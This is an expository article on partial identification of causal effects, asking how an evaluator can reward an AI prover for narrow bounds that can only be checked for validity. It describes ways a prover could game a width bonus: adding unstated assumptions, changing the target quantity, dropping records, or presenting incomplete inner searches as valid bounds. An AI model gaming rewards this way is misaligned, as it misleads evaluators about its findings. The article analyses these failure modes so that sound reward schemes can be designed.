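# Rewarding Tight Bounds When Only Their Validity Can Be Checked

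## Valid bounds, sharp bounds and why only one of them is easy to check

Partial identification is the branch of statistics and econometrics that studies questions for which the available data and assumptions give only a range of answers. Many questions about cause and effect are of this kind. For example, a school can count how many of its pupils took an optional course and how many passed the test afterwards, but not how many of those who took the course would have passed without it, because no pupil sits the same test both with and without having taken the course. Even a complete record of every pupil can only narrow that number to an interval.

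Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, finds bounds of this kind as early as 1921, when Corrado Gini bounded the slope of a regression line in the presence of measurement error, and dates the systematic research programme from the economist Charles Manski's work, beginning in 1989. According to Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, researchers had mostly looked for assumptions strong enough to give an exact value. With partial identification, they instead start from assumptions that someone is prepared to defend and work out what follows, however little that may be.

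An AI model rewarded only for giving correct intervals can give ones too wide to be informative. For example, the interval from −100 to +100 percentage points contains any effect a course could have on a pass rate. The reward therefore has to depend on narrowness as well as correctness. But an *evaluator*, the person or program that checks and rewards answers, can often confirm that an interval is correct without being able to tell how narrow a correct interval could be.

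### Target quantity, identified set, bound

The *target quantity* is the number we want to know. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, call stating it indispensable, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a study serves its purpose. Their standard case is the average treatment effect. Let X = 1 for a person who gets the treatment and X = 0 for one who does not, and let Y be the outcome. Each person has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population. We can observe only one of the two outcomes for any person, so the other has to come from assumptions or stay unknown.

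This ignorance differs from sampling error. Cooper and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty due to having too few observations and structural uncertainty, which would persist with infinite data. Only structural uncertainty matters below, so all percentages are exact shares of a population.

In statistics, a model is a full description of such a population: what kinds of people it contains, in what proportions, and how each kind would act and fare in every circumstance. Usually many models fit the same data and assumptions. The *identified set* is the set of values these models give for the target quantity. A *valid bound* is an interval that contains the whole identified set, and the *sharp bound* is the narrowest valid interval, which no one can narrow without new data or new assumptions. Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp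 Analytical Causal Bounds*, test sharpness by requiring that, for each end of the interval, some model fits the data and assumptions and has an effect exactly equal to that endpoint. *Looseness* is how much wider a valid bound is than the sharp one. A *vacuous answer* is a valid interval too wide to inform anyone.

Other authors use different terminology. Kline and Tamer call any set that provably contains the true value "an" identified set, and only the exact one "the sharp identified set". Molinari calls the exact set the sharp identification region and anything larger an outer region.

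### An invitation, a course and a test

A small example makes the distance between valid and sharp visible. A school holds a lottery for invitations to an optional course. Let Z = 1 for a pupil who gets an invitation and Z = 0 for one who does not. X = 1 means that the pupil takes the course, which is open to everybody, and Y = 1 means that the pupil passes the test. The school records these shares:

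| | Skips, fails (X=0, Y=0) | Skips, passes (X=0, Y=1) | Takes, fails (X=1, Y=0) | Takes, passes (X=1, Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited (Z=0) | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Invited (Z=1) | 0 | 30% | 0 | 70% |

The target quantity is the average effect of X on Y, which is the pass rate if every pupil took the course minus the pass rate if none did.

Two assumptions connect the table to that number. First, Z is independent of all the potential outcomes jointly, because a lottery decides who gets an invitation. The invited and the uninvited therefore contain the same mix of people, whatever combination of traits one looks at. Second, the invitation affects the test result only through the course, which is called the exclusion restriction. A variable that influences the treatment and satisfies both conditions is an *instrument*. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification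 of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, give as the model case a double-blind drug trial in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. They warn that no version of either condition is guaranteed when an instrument is observed rather than randomly assigned, such as the region where a patient lives. In the school example, both conditions hold by stipulation. The figures are artificial, and extreme enough that the five valid answers differ.

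Before anyone looks at the table, the effect can lie anywhere in [−1, 1].

Data from the uninvited pupils alone bound the course's effect on the pass rate to [0, 1]. Because of the lottery, these pupils represent all pupils. Sixty per cent of them took the course and passed, so the pass rate with the course is between 60% and 100%. Forty per cent skipped it and failed, so the pass rate without the course is between 0% and 60%. The difference is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. Swanson and colleagues point out that when treatment and outcome have two values each, filling in the unseen outcomes with their extremes always gives an interval of width 1, which always includes zero.

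For the invited group, the same reasoning gives a pass rate between 70% and 100% with the course and between 30% and 100% without it, so the effect is between −0.3 and 0.7. Both groups represent the same population, so the effect must lie in both intervals, which means it lies in [0, 0.7].

We can get tighter bounds by combining the groups one step earlier, at the level of the pass rates. With the course, the pass rate is at least 60% according to one group and at least 70% according to the other, so it lies between 70% and 100%. Without the course, it lies between 30% and 60%. Subtracting gives [0.1, 0.7], which statisticians call the *natural bounds*. The improvement comes from intersecting the ranges before subtracting, without extra data or assumptions, and it is enough to show that the course helps on average.

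We can still do better by sorting pupils into four types according to their two potential outcomes: those who fail either way, those whom the course helps (they fail without it and pass with it), those whom it hurts, and those who pass either way. Because invitations are assigned by lottery, each type makes up the same share of the invited as of the uninvited.

Every invited pupil passed, so none of them would fail both with and without the course. It follows that no uninvited pupil would either. But 40% of the uninvited pupils skipped the course and failed. These pupils would have passed had they taken it, so the course's effect on them is 1.

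There are also no pupils whom the course hurts. In the uninvited group, such a pupil would either have skipped the course and passed or taken it and failed, and nobody there did either. The 30% of invited pupils who skipped the course and passed would therefore also have passed if they had taken it, so its effect on them is 0.

That accounts for 70% of the population. The remaining 30% pass with the course, but we can't tell whether they would pass without it. The average effect is 0.4 if all of them would and 0.7 if none would. Both cases match the school's table, so the sharp bound is [0.4, 0.7].

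| Interval | Width | Looseness | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2.0 | 1.7 | nothing |
| [0, 1] | 1.0 | 0.7 | the uninvited alone |
| [0, 0.7] | 0.7 | 0.4 | both groups' intervals for the effect |
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.6 | 0.3 | both groups' intervals for each pass rate |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.3 | 0 | shares of types, equal in both groups |

Uninvited pupils who skip the course all fail, and invited pupils who skip it all pass, so no pupil skips it regardless of the invitation. Forty per cent skip it only when uninvited, 30% skip it only when invited, and the remaining 30% take it in either case. This last group are the undetermined pupils, because nobody ever sees how they would do without the course and the table can't be used to work it out.

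### From the natural bounds to the sharp ones

The narrowing from [0.1, 0.7] to [0.4, 0.7] resembles a step in the field's history. James Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 derived the natural bounds. In the mid-1990s, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found a method that gives narrower intervals on some of the same data.

Their method automates the sorting done by hand above. *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2010) lists all the types. Responses to the invitation divide people into never-takers, compliers (who take the treatment only if invited), defiers (who take it only if not invited) and always-takers. Combining these four groups with the four possible responses to the treatment gives 16 types. Their shares amount to 15 free numbers, since they must add up to one, but a table like the school's supplies only six. Many mixtures of types therefore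 produce the same table, which is why the result is an interval.

Each recorded share is a sum of type shares, and the average effect is the share of people helped minus the share hurt. Finding the smallest and largest effects that the table allows is therefore a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights. Balke and Pearl used a computer algebra system to solve it for all possible tables. In Swanson and colleagues' presentation of the results, the lower bound is the largest of eight expressions in the observed shares, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight. Four of the eight expressions on each side are the natural bounds. For the school, one of the other four expressions for the lower bound gives 0.4.

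Where did the extra precision come from? In a letter to Pearl's blog, *Intuition for tight bounds under noncompliance* (2001), the doctoral student Erich Battistin asked exactly that: which information does the new method exploit that Manski's does not? The answer lies in how much of the independence assumption each method uses. The natural bounds need only that the invitation is independent of Y(0) and, separately, of Y(1), so that each pass rate is the same in both groups. The narrower bounds need independence of the pair, so that each *combination* of the two outcomes is equally common in both groups. Here is a population in which the effect is 0.1:

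| Type | Uninvited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 30% | 0 |
| Helped by the course | 10% | 40% |
| Hurt by the course | 0 | 30% |
| Passes either way | 60% | 30% |

This population reproduces the school's data. In both groups 70% would pass with the course and 60% without it, so the weaker assumption holds. But the mix of types differs greatly between the groups, which a fair lottery rules out. Someone who relies only on the separate pass rates cannot exclude this population, so for that person [0.1, 0.7] is the sharp bound. Swanson and colleagues likewise note that calling the Balke-Pearl interval "the sharp bounds" causes confusion, because the natural bounds are also sharp under the weaker assumption, which they label (4). For the school, where joint independence is stipulated, the natural bounds are loose by 0.3.

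Swanson and colleagues also say that the two intervals differ if and only if the data violate at least one of four inequalities. One of these requires that the share of people who skip the treatment and have Y = 1 be no higher among the invited than among the uninvited. The school data violate it, because the shares are 30% and zero. Under the assumptions made here, a violation implies that the population contains defiers, such as the 30% of pupils who skip the course only when invited. Defiers are rare in many real settings, so the natural bounds are often the best available there.

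### The evaluator's problem

Suppose an AI model, in the role that the theory of proofs calls the *prover*, submits the interval [0.1, 0.7]. The evaluator can check in a minute that the interval is valid by repeating the arithmetic on the pass rates. Validity means that none of the infinitely many models that fit the data and the assumptions has an effect outside the interval, but a short argument covers them all. Evidence that lets the evaluator verify this is called a *certificate*.

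There may be no comparable check for narrowness. To show that the interval is loose, someone must find an argument that proves a narrower one. Showing that it is sharp requires a *witness model* for each end, meaning a fully specified population that fits the data and assumptions and attains that value. When nobody has done either, the evaluator knows only that nobody has succeeded so far, and does not know whether anyone searched hard.

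Width is a poor guide to whether bounds are sharp. Swanson and colleagues applied both kinds of bounds to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery gave low-income adults access to public health insurance. For the effect of coverage on whether a person visited an emergency department, the natural and Balke-Pearl bounds are both [−0.287, 0.452]. This interval has width 0.739 and cannot be narrowed under the same assumptions. In a school where 55% of the uninvited students skip the course and fail and 45% take it and fail, while 45% of the invited students skip it and fail and 55% take it and pass, the natural bounds are [0.10, 0.55]. These are much narrower than Oregon's, but the sharp bound is the single number 0.55. An evaluator who rewarded narrow width alone would give the school's natural bounds a higher reward than Oregon's, even though only the school's could be tightened.

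An evaluator who can compute the sharp bound can compare the reported bound with it and needs no special reward scheme. This is easy in the running example, where a laptop can instantly solve a linear programme with 16 unknowns, one per type. The example was kept small so that the right answer stays in view, but the number of types grows fast. For a two-valued treatment, an instrument with ℓ values and an outcome with n values, Boushehrian and colleagues count 2^ℓ·n² types, which is 16 when ℓ and n are both 2. With twenty school districts as the instrument and ten test grades as the outcome, there are about 105 million.

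Boushehrian and colleagues prove that any formula for a sharp end of the interval, written as the largest or smallest of a list of linear expressions, needs a list that grows exponentially with the number of outcome values. Several earlier papers had claimed or conjectured that shorter formulas could be sharp. The theorem applies to formulas meant to hold for every possible data set, and solving the linear programme for one data set can still take little computation. For two-valued instruments, their software lists all the expressions in milliseconds, even when the outcome takes many values. If a prover gives an evaluator a compact formula for an outcome with many values, the formula may be valid for all data but cannot be sharp for all data.

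Many causal questions do not reduce to linear programmes. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) shows that essentially every causal question about variables with finitely many values can be written as a polynomial programme, where the unknowns may multiply one another. Such programmes are NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. The paper's software reached the sharp bound within seconds on the problems they tried, but the evaluator cannot count on the search always ending in time.

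Whether an unfinished search gives a valid bound also depends on the direction of the search. Duarte and colleagues distinguish an algorithm that works from outside, starting with a wide valid interval and trimming it, from one that works from inside, collecting models that fit and stretching the interval to cover them. If stopped early, the first returns a valid but loose interval, while the second returns one that is too narrow and may miss the true value. A prover who is paid for narrowness has an incentive to submit the second kind of result as if it were the first, so the validity check has to come before any payment for narrowness.

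Human researchers face the same asymmetry. *Adding covariates to bounds* (2025) notes that not all published bounds are the narrowest possible. It studies a method that computes the Balke-Pearl bounds separately for subgroups of a population and averages them. A 2007 paper showed that the averaged bounds are valid and no wider than those that ignore the subgroups. A proof that they are sharp, for binary variables and under two specific assumptions, came only in 2025. Kline and Tamer write that the sharp set is preferable, but that in many cases a valid one is the most that anyone can prove, and they caution against prioritizing sharpness too much over credible assumptions.

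A loose bound is often good enough. Molinari notes that outer regions may be enough to determine, for instance, whether a policy does no harm. In the school example, the natural bounds of [0.1, 0.7] already show that the course helps. But if the course is worth its cost only when it raises the pass rate by at least 30 percentage points, those bounds leave the decision open, while [0.4, 0.7] settles it. So the evaluator has reason to reward tighter bounds, even without knowing whether the bounds it has can be tightened.

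Three reward schemes could encourage tighter bounds. A *width bonus* grows as a verified interval gets narrower. This gives the prover a reason to reduce the width from 0.6 to 0.3, but the evaluator who sets the scale cannot tell whether 0.6 is a lazy result or the best possible. A *record rule* rewards a prover for beating the best verified bound so far, so provers set the standard for one another. If the narrowest verified interval has width 0.6, a prover who proves [0.4, 0.7] gets the reward. A *challenge* rewards a second prover for showing that the accepted bound can be tightened. The evaluator does not have to compute the sharp bound in any of these schemes. However, they all depend on some prover being able to find the better argument, which for the natural bounds took researchers from 1989 to 1995.

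## Fixing the question and the assumptions before any reward is offered

A prover can narrow a bound by reasoning better from the permitted assumptions or by assuming more. A width bonus rewards both, and assuming more takes far less work. In the school example, the sharp bound has width 0.3 only because nobody knows whether the undetermined 30% of pupils would pass without the course. A prover can assume that they would all pass, which makes the average effect exactly 0.4, or that they would all fail, which makes it 0.7. If the prover assumes that the course helps them as much as it helps everyone else on average, the effect is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. All three answers have width zero and fit the school's table, so each would earn the largest bonus, although the prover has found out nothing about those pupils.

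Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the trade-off behind this the law of decreasing credibility: the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. According to Manski, researchers are already tempted to assume far more than they can defend, because scientists reward strong, novel findings and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. A width bonus would give an AI model the same incentive.

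Often several assumptions each give an exact answer, but the answers conflict. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) describe three common ways to predict what would have happened without a new policy. Suppose that a state's murder rate was 10 per 100,000 before a new law and 9 after it, while the rate in a neighbouring state without the law rose from 6 to 8. If nothing but the law changed in the first state, its rate would have stayed at 10 without the law. If the two states are alike, it would have been 8. If both rates would have risen by the same amount, it would have been 12. Depending on the assumption, the law prevented one murder per 100,000, caused one, or prevented three. Dominitz and Manski note that the three assumptions generally do not all hold at once, and that perhaps none of them holds.

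### What the evaluator has to fix

Before offering a reward, the evaluator should write down the target quantity, the dataset, the complete list of permitted assumptions and the form of the answer. If any of these is left open, the prover can narrow the answer without better reasoning.

A prover who may choose the target quantity can narrow the interval by answering a different question, as an election experiment reanalysed by Cooper and colleagues shows. In 2006, randomly chosen voters in Michigan received a letter saying that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted in the August primary. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green later used the letters as an instrument to test whether voting in August made people more likely to vote in November. Under the standard assumptions, the average effect over all voters lies in [−0.520, 0.397]. For the 8% whom the letter persuaded to vote, the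 same assumptions give a single number, about 0.13 by the figures in the reanalysis. Switching from the first quantity to the second therefore cuts the width from 0.917 to zero.

The dataset should also be fixed in advance, because a prover who may discard records could keep only the uninvited pupils who skipped the course and failed, for whom the effect is exactly 1.

The form of the answer matters when the identified set has gaps. Suppose the evaluator's list includes the assumption that the course makes the difference for either all or none of the pupils who would take it in any case. The average effect is then either 0.4 or 0.7. The narrowest interval containing both values has width 0.3, but a prover who may submit any set can answer {0.4, 0.7}, which has total length zero. Gaps cannot occur when all the constraints are linear, as in the original example, but they can when the constraints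 multiply unknowns together.

Cooper and colleagues' software takes the target quantity, a diagram of what may cause what, any further assumptions and the data as separate inputs. They recommend stating the assumptions as soon as the target quantity is defined, perhaps in a public plan registered before the analysis. Proof checking offers a working example of such a rule. In Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, a tool called Comparator checks a submitted solution against a trusted file. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the trusted file and uses only axioms from a permitted list. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that without such a list, a solver can "prove" any claim that the problem file happens to contain as an axiom.

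### Assumptions that contradict the data

A fixed list of assumptions can be faulty. Suppose the school's list contains a third assumption, that there are no defiers, meaning pupils who do the opposite of what the invitation encourages. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) includes this assumption among the three standard conditions for a valid instrument, along with exclusion and random assignment.

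With this assumption, the invitation can change behaviour only by getting some pupils to take the course. Uptake is 60% without an invitation and 70% with one, so these pupils, the compliers, make up 10% of the school. The pass rate is 60% without an invitation and 100% with one. Since the invitation affects the result only through the course, the compliers must account for the whole difference, and the average effect on them is

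(1.0 − 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.6) = 4.

But the effect on a pass rate cannot exceed 1. The third assumption contradicts the school's table, which showed that 30% of the pupils are defiers. Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, shows that the strongest test possible with the data is to check whether the calculated share of compliers with any given outcome is negative. At the school, the share of pupils who are compliers and would pass without the course is calculated as the share of uninvited pupils who skip it and pass, minus the same share among invited pupils, which gives 0% − 30% = −30%.

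An estimate of 4 is an obvious warning, but other arguments from the same premises lead to a believable answer. If there are no defiers, 30% of the school are never-takers, students who skip the course in any case.

- *The effect is at most 0.7.* Invited pupils who skip the course all pass, so the never-takers pass without it and the course cannot help them. Only the other 70% of pupils can benefit.
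- *The effect is at least 0.7.* The compliers contribute 0.4 to the average, which is the whole difference in pass rates. Uninvited pupils who skip the course all fail, so the never-takers fail without it. They would pass with it, because every invited pupil passes and so nobody fails either way. That adds 0.3. The remaining pupils pass with the course, so they cannot lower the total.

Together the two arguments prove that the effect is exactly 0.7. Each step follows from the premises, and the result lies inside the true sharp bound, so it doesn't look suspicious. A prover can also derive any other number. The never-takers' pass rate without the course is 1 when derived from the invited group and 0 when derived from the uninvited group, so 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number is zero, so the prover can add any number to either end of an interval.

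*Prove What You Can* (2026) reports this problem in a system that translates premises from ordinary language into formulas and tries to prove conclusions from them. One component changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the formulas contradicted one another, so every claim was provable, and the system answered "true" because it tried each claim before its negation. Another 28 answers also came from contradictory formulas and were right only because the correct answer happened to be "true".

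The evaluator can prevent this by requiring one witness model, a population that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data, before paying for any narrow interval. For the school's original two assumptions, one such model is the population in which all the undetermined pupils would pass without the course. It reproduces the table and has an effect of 0.4. When the no-defiers assumption is added, no population satisfies all the assumptions and reproduces the table. The evaluator needs only one witness model per list of assumptions, and can find it or pay someone to find it before the contest opens.

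A test that takes less work is to replace the conclusion of a Lean proof with a meaningless placeholder, as Mei and Douglas (2026) do in *Beyond LLM Judge*. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because its hypotheses contradict each other. Mei and Douglas added this test after an AI check approved a theorem as a faithful translation even though two of its hypotheses were incompatible. The test catches only proofs that would work for any conclusion, so it would miss the argument for 0.7, whose steps lead only to that number. A witness model rules out both kinds of proof.

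### Disjoint answers from the same assumptions

A loose bound can miss the truth when the data refute the model, as Li, Kédagni and Mourifié (2022) show in *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models*. The identified set is then empty, and an interval can contain the empty set without containing the truth. Researchers usually regard a loose bound as safe because it contains the identified set and perhaps some extra values, but that reasoning doesn't hold in this case.

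For example, suppose a researcher assumes that some rate is the same in two towns. The data show that the rate is between 0 and 0.2 in the first town and between 0.8 and 1 in the second, so the assumption is false. But with many towns, researchers often impose only weighted averages of such conditions, because that is easier to compute. Equal weights give [0.4, 0.6], and a weight of three quarters on the first town gives [0.2, 0.4]. Someone who imposes both averages concludes that the rate is exactly 0.4, which is outside both towns' ranges. Li and colleagues prove that suitable weights can produce any number in the gap between those ranges, so a researcher has more "exact" answers to choose from when the assumption is further from the truth.

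Li and colleagues' general theorem covers many commonly used models. The data refute a model in this class if and only if two parts of it, each compatible with the data, give bounds that do not overlap. Li and colleagues also simulated three firms deciding whether to enter a market, and fitted a model that leaves out part of the competition between them. As the omitted part grew, a widely used bound on one firm's effect on another became narrower and eventually excluded the true value, so a reward for narrow bounds would have increased as the model got worse. Two other selections of conditions from the same model gave one range above the true value and one below it.

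If two provers work from the same list of assumptions and both submit verified bounds that do not overlap, no model can satisfy both the assumptions and the data. The evaluator should then suspend the contest rather than reward the narrower interval. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a language model making the same inference in logic. The language model found that neither a claim nor its negation was compatible with the premises, then tested the premises alone and concluded that they were contradictory.

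The inference changes if the evaluator already has a witness model, because every valid bound must contain that model's effect. Any two valid bounds must therefore overlap, and an interval that leaves out the effect is invalid. For example, if a prover assumes without saying so that there are no defiers and submits 0.7 under the school's original list, the evaluator can tell that the answer is wrong because the witness model has an effect of 0.4.

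Agreement between provers is weaker evidence, because they may all have used the same part of a refuted model. The evaluator also cannot always check by computation whether the identified set is empty. Li and colleagues note that a complete test is as hard as finding the sharp bound, and this difficulty is why researchers use loose bounds. When nobody has found a witness model, it is safest to withhold the width bonus.

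### Published claims that rest on one assumption

Cooper and colleagues found both contradictory and fragile assumptions in published research. One example is a study of whether bombing hamlets in the Vietnam War strengthened the Viet Cong's control of them. In one of its analyses, the instrument was control of a hamlet in July 1969, the treatment was bombing nearby and the outcome was control in December. Using the software, they found that no model fits the data if the instrument is as good as random and affects the outcome only through bombing. Some groups of comparable hamlets differed greatly in July control but hardly at all in bombing, yet their December control differed sharply. The original estimate, an effect of 9 points on a 5-point scale, was a warning much like the school's 4. Because Cooper and colleagues tested only one specification and made some choices of their own in testing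 it, the study's other evidence may still support its conclusion.

In the Michigan experiment, the data do not refute the assumptions, but the conclusion depends heavily on one of them, that the letter did not directly affect voting in November. The letter may have done this by reminding people that voting is a civic duty. It raised November turnout by only about 1 percentage point, so if slightly more than 1% of voters responded in this way, their responses could explain the whole increase, and even the sign of the effect would be unknown. A witness model cannot reveal how much the conclusion depends on this assumption, because it shows only that the assumptions could be true.

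Another reanalysis concerns racial bias in the use of force by New York police, measured among people whom officers stopped. The original authors assumed that officers never stop a white person whom they would not have stopped if that person were Black. They also assumed that officers use force at least as often in encounters where they would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a Black person. Cooper and colleagues computed the sharp bound on the effect of race under different versions of these assumptions:

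| Assumptions | Sharp bound | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Both | [0.106, 0.121] | 0.015 |
| Without the assumption about force | [0.074, 0.121] | 0.047 |
| Up to 5% of stops of white people may violate the assumption about stops | [0.020, 0.207] | 0.187 |
| Without the assumption about stops | [−0.237, 0.207] | 0.444 |

### One reward scale for each list of assumptions

All four intervals in the table are sharp, so no prover could narrow any of them by better reasoning. The widest is still about 30 times as wide as the narrowest, and that difference comes entirely from the assumptions. Under a single reward scale, a prover could therefore earn more just by choosing stronger assumptions. The evaluator should instead run a separate contest for each list of assumptions, with its own scale, and compare submissions only within a contest. A common scale would have to set how much narrower an interval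 must be to make up for a given loss of credibility. Under Manski's law, credibility falls as assumptions get stronger, but the law doesn't give the size of the fall, so it can't be used to set such a scale.

An interval that is valid under a short list of assumptions stays valid when the evaluator adds more, so it can still count in the contest for the longer list. An interval that is valid under the longer list may not be valid under the shorter one. Manski recommends starting with weak, credible assumptions and then studying what stronger ones add. An evaluator can do this with a series of lists, each containing the one before. Li and colleagues show that when each version of the assumptions implies the next weaker one, as in such a series, the versions that the data do not rule out cannot contradict one another.

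Fixing the list of assumptions has a drawback, since a good new assumption can help more than a clever proof. In a simulation by Cooper and colleagues, the true effect of college on voter turnout was 0.13 and the first bound was [−0.16, 0.84]. They added the assumption that people from richer families would vote at least as often on average as people from poorer ones, whatever their education. This raised the lower end to 0.10, enough to show that the effect is positive. Provers should be free to propose such assumptions. The evaluator can use subject knowledge to judge a proposal, ask for a witness model and open a new contest to all provers. Any payment for the proposal should not depend on how much it narrows the bound, because that would again reward provers for assuming more.

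## Checking that a submitted bound is valid

Each submitted bound needs a certificate that shows it holds for every population compatible with the assumptions and the data. A prover can certify each end of the school's interval with eight numbers.

### A certificate made of weights

Suppose a prover claims that the average effect of the course is at least 0.4, and submits a weight for each cell of the school's table:

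| | Skips, fails | Skips, passes | Takes, fails | Takes, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Invited | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Each of the 16 types of pupil falls into one cell when uninvited and one when invited, and the evaluator adds the two weights. For example, compliers whom the course helps skip it and fail when uninvited (+1), and take it and pass when invited (0), so their total is 1. These are the totals for all the types:

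| Response to the course | Effect | Never-takers | Compliers | Defiers | Always-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Helped | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hurt | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Passes either way | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

No total is larger than the effect in the same row, which is all the evaluator has to check about the weights. Because the lottery gives both groups the same mix of types, the average total over the whole school equals each cell's weight times its recorded share, added up over the eight cells. The uninvited pupils who skip the course and fail contribute 1 × 0.4, and every other cell has a weight or a share of zero, so the average total is 0.4. Since no pupil's total exceeds the effect on that pupil, the average effect is at least 0.4, whatever mixture of types the school contains.

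In symbols, let q_t be the unknown share of type t and e_t the effect on it. Let p_c be the recorded share in cell c and w_c its weight, and let a_ct be 1 if type t can appear in cell c and 0 if not. The data require p_c = Σ_t a_ct q_t. If Σ_c w_c a_ct ≤ e_t for every type, then

Σ_c w_c p_c = Σ_t q_t (Σ_c w_c a_ct) ≤ Σ_t q_t e_t.

The evaluator can compute the left side, and the right side is the average effect. The last step uses nothing about the unknown shares except that none of them is negative.

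For the upper end, the totals must never fall *below* the effects. We give weight 1 to invited pupils who take the course and pass and to invited pupils who skip it and fail, and 0 to everyone else. A pupil whom the course helps is in one of these two cells whether they take it or not, so their total is 1. All other types have an effect of 0 or −1 and a total of at least 0. The average effect is therefore at most 0.7 + 0 = 0.7.

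Finding the best weights is also a linear programme, called the *dual* of the original one. The original programme minimises the effect over possible populations, and the dual maximises the lower bound over possible weights. Any weights that pass the check give a valid bound, and by a theorem called strong duality, the best weights give exactly the smallest possible effect. Every sharp bound in a linear problem therefore has a certificate, so a prover with the right answer can always prove that it is valid.

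A prover who wants a narrower interval might raise the weight for invited pupils who take the course and pass. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 lifts the claimed lower bound to 0.575. But always-takers who pass either way then have a total of 0.25, which exceeds their effect of 0, so the evaluator rejects the certificate.

The comparison with the effects doesn't involve the data, so the same weights give a valid lower bound for any other school with a lottery of this kind, though the bound may be loose. For the second school described earlier, the effect is exactly 0.55, but these weights give a lower bound of only −0.35.

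Checking is easy even when there are too many types to list, as in the earlier example with twenty districts and ten grades. For each pair of potential grades, the evaluator only needs the largest total. To find it, the evaluator takes the larger of two weights in each district (one for skipping the course and one for taking it) and adds these up across districts. This leaves 100 inequalities to check, one for each pair of grades.

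*A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (Sachs, Jonzon and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of causal questions that are always linear. The variables must fall into two groups, where the first group may affect the second but not the reverse, and no hidden cause affects both. Within each group, a hidden cause may affect every variable. In the school example, the invitation is the first group, and the course and the test are the second. For a larger class of problems, the method leaves out some true constraints, so its bounds are still valid but may be loose.

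### When the unknowns multiply

A list of weights is no longer enough when unknown shares are multiplied together. Suppose the evaluator picks two of the school's undetermined pupils at random and asks how likely the course is to help the first but not the second. If the course helps a share p of these pupils, the probability is p(1 − p), and the data allow any p from 0 to 1.

A prover can bound p(1 − p) from above without knowing where its maximum lies. If p is between a and b, then p is at most b and 1 − p is at most 1 − a, so the product is at most b(1 − a). Over the whole range from 0 to 1, this gives an upper bound of 1. Splitting the range in half gives 0.5 for each half, and splitting it into quarters gives 0.25 for the two outer quarters and 0.375 for the two inner ones. A population with p = 0.5 attains 0.25, so the outer quarters cannot contain anything higher, and the prover can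 stop searching them. Halving the inner quarters lowers the overall bound to 0.3125. Further splits bring it as close to 0.25 as the prover likes, and the largest bound across the pieces is a valid upper bound at every stage.

This method is called *branch-and-bound*. Duarte and colleagues use it for polynomial problems, with sloping linear functions in place of the constants above. Each branch has a *dual envelope*, a pair of linear functions, one lying above the target quantity everywhere in the branch and the other below it. The upper function's highest point and the lower function's lowest point are easy to find and can only lie outside the true range, so the interval is valid whenever the user stops the search. The software also reports how loose the interval could still be. In one simulation, where some people's treatments and outcomes were both missing from the data, the interval converged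 on a single number, −0.25, while a commonly used method gives [−0.72, 0.40].

The final list of branches, with their linear functions, can serve as a certificate. The evaluator checks that the branches cover all possibilities and that each function stays on the correct side of the target quantity. However, the certificate can be long, because the time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

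Provers may prefer a faster method. A standard optimiser starts from one population that fits the data, makes small changes that raise the effect, and stops when no small change helps. It then does the same to lower the effect, and reports the two values as an interval. A population that no small change can improve is the best one overall in a linear problem, but may not be in a polynomial one. An example is the earlier assumption that the course makes the difference for either all or none of the pupils who would take it in any case. If h is the share of the school's pupils who are in this group and whom the course helps, the assumption means that h(0.3 − h) = 0, so h is either 0 or 0.3. An optimiser that starts at h = 0 finds no other population nearby that satisfies the assumption. It stops in both directions and reports that the effect is exactly 0.4, although it could also be 0.7. The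 population it found fits the data, but its failure to find a more extreme one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Proofs that software checks

Some valid arguments fit neither format, such as those that bound an outcome that can take any real value or derive a formula for every possible table. The prover can write such an argument in a formal language and let software check each step. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, distinguishes proof assistants such as Lean, which give the author full control over the proof, from verification languages such as Dafny, in which the author attaches conditions to a program and an automatic solver does the routine logic. With either, the evaluator has to read the statement being proved but doesn't have to follow the proof. For the school, the statement should be that the average effect lies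 between 0.4 and 0.7 for *every* list of 16 non-negative shares that reproduces the table.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) shows how AI systems can divide this work. It uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs and an evaluator scores the results. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, and found a new construction in three dimensions. A second AI system proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third translated that proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

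### Margins for sampling error

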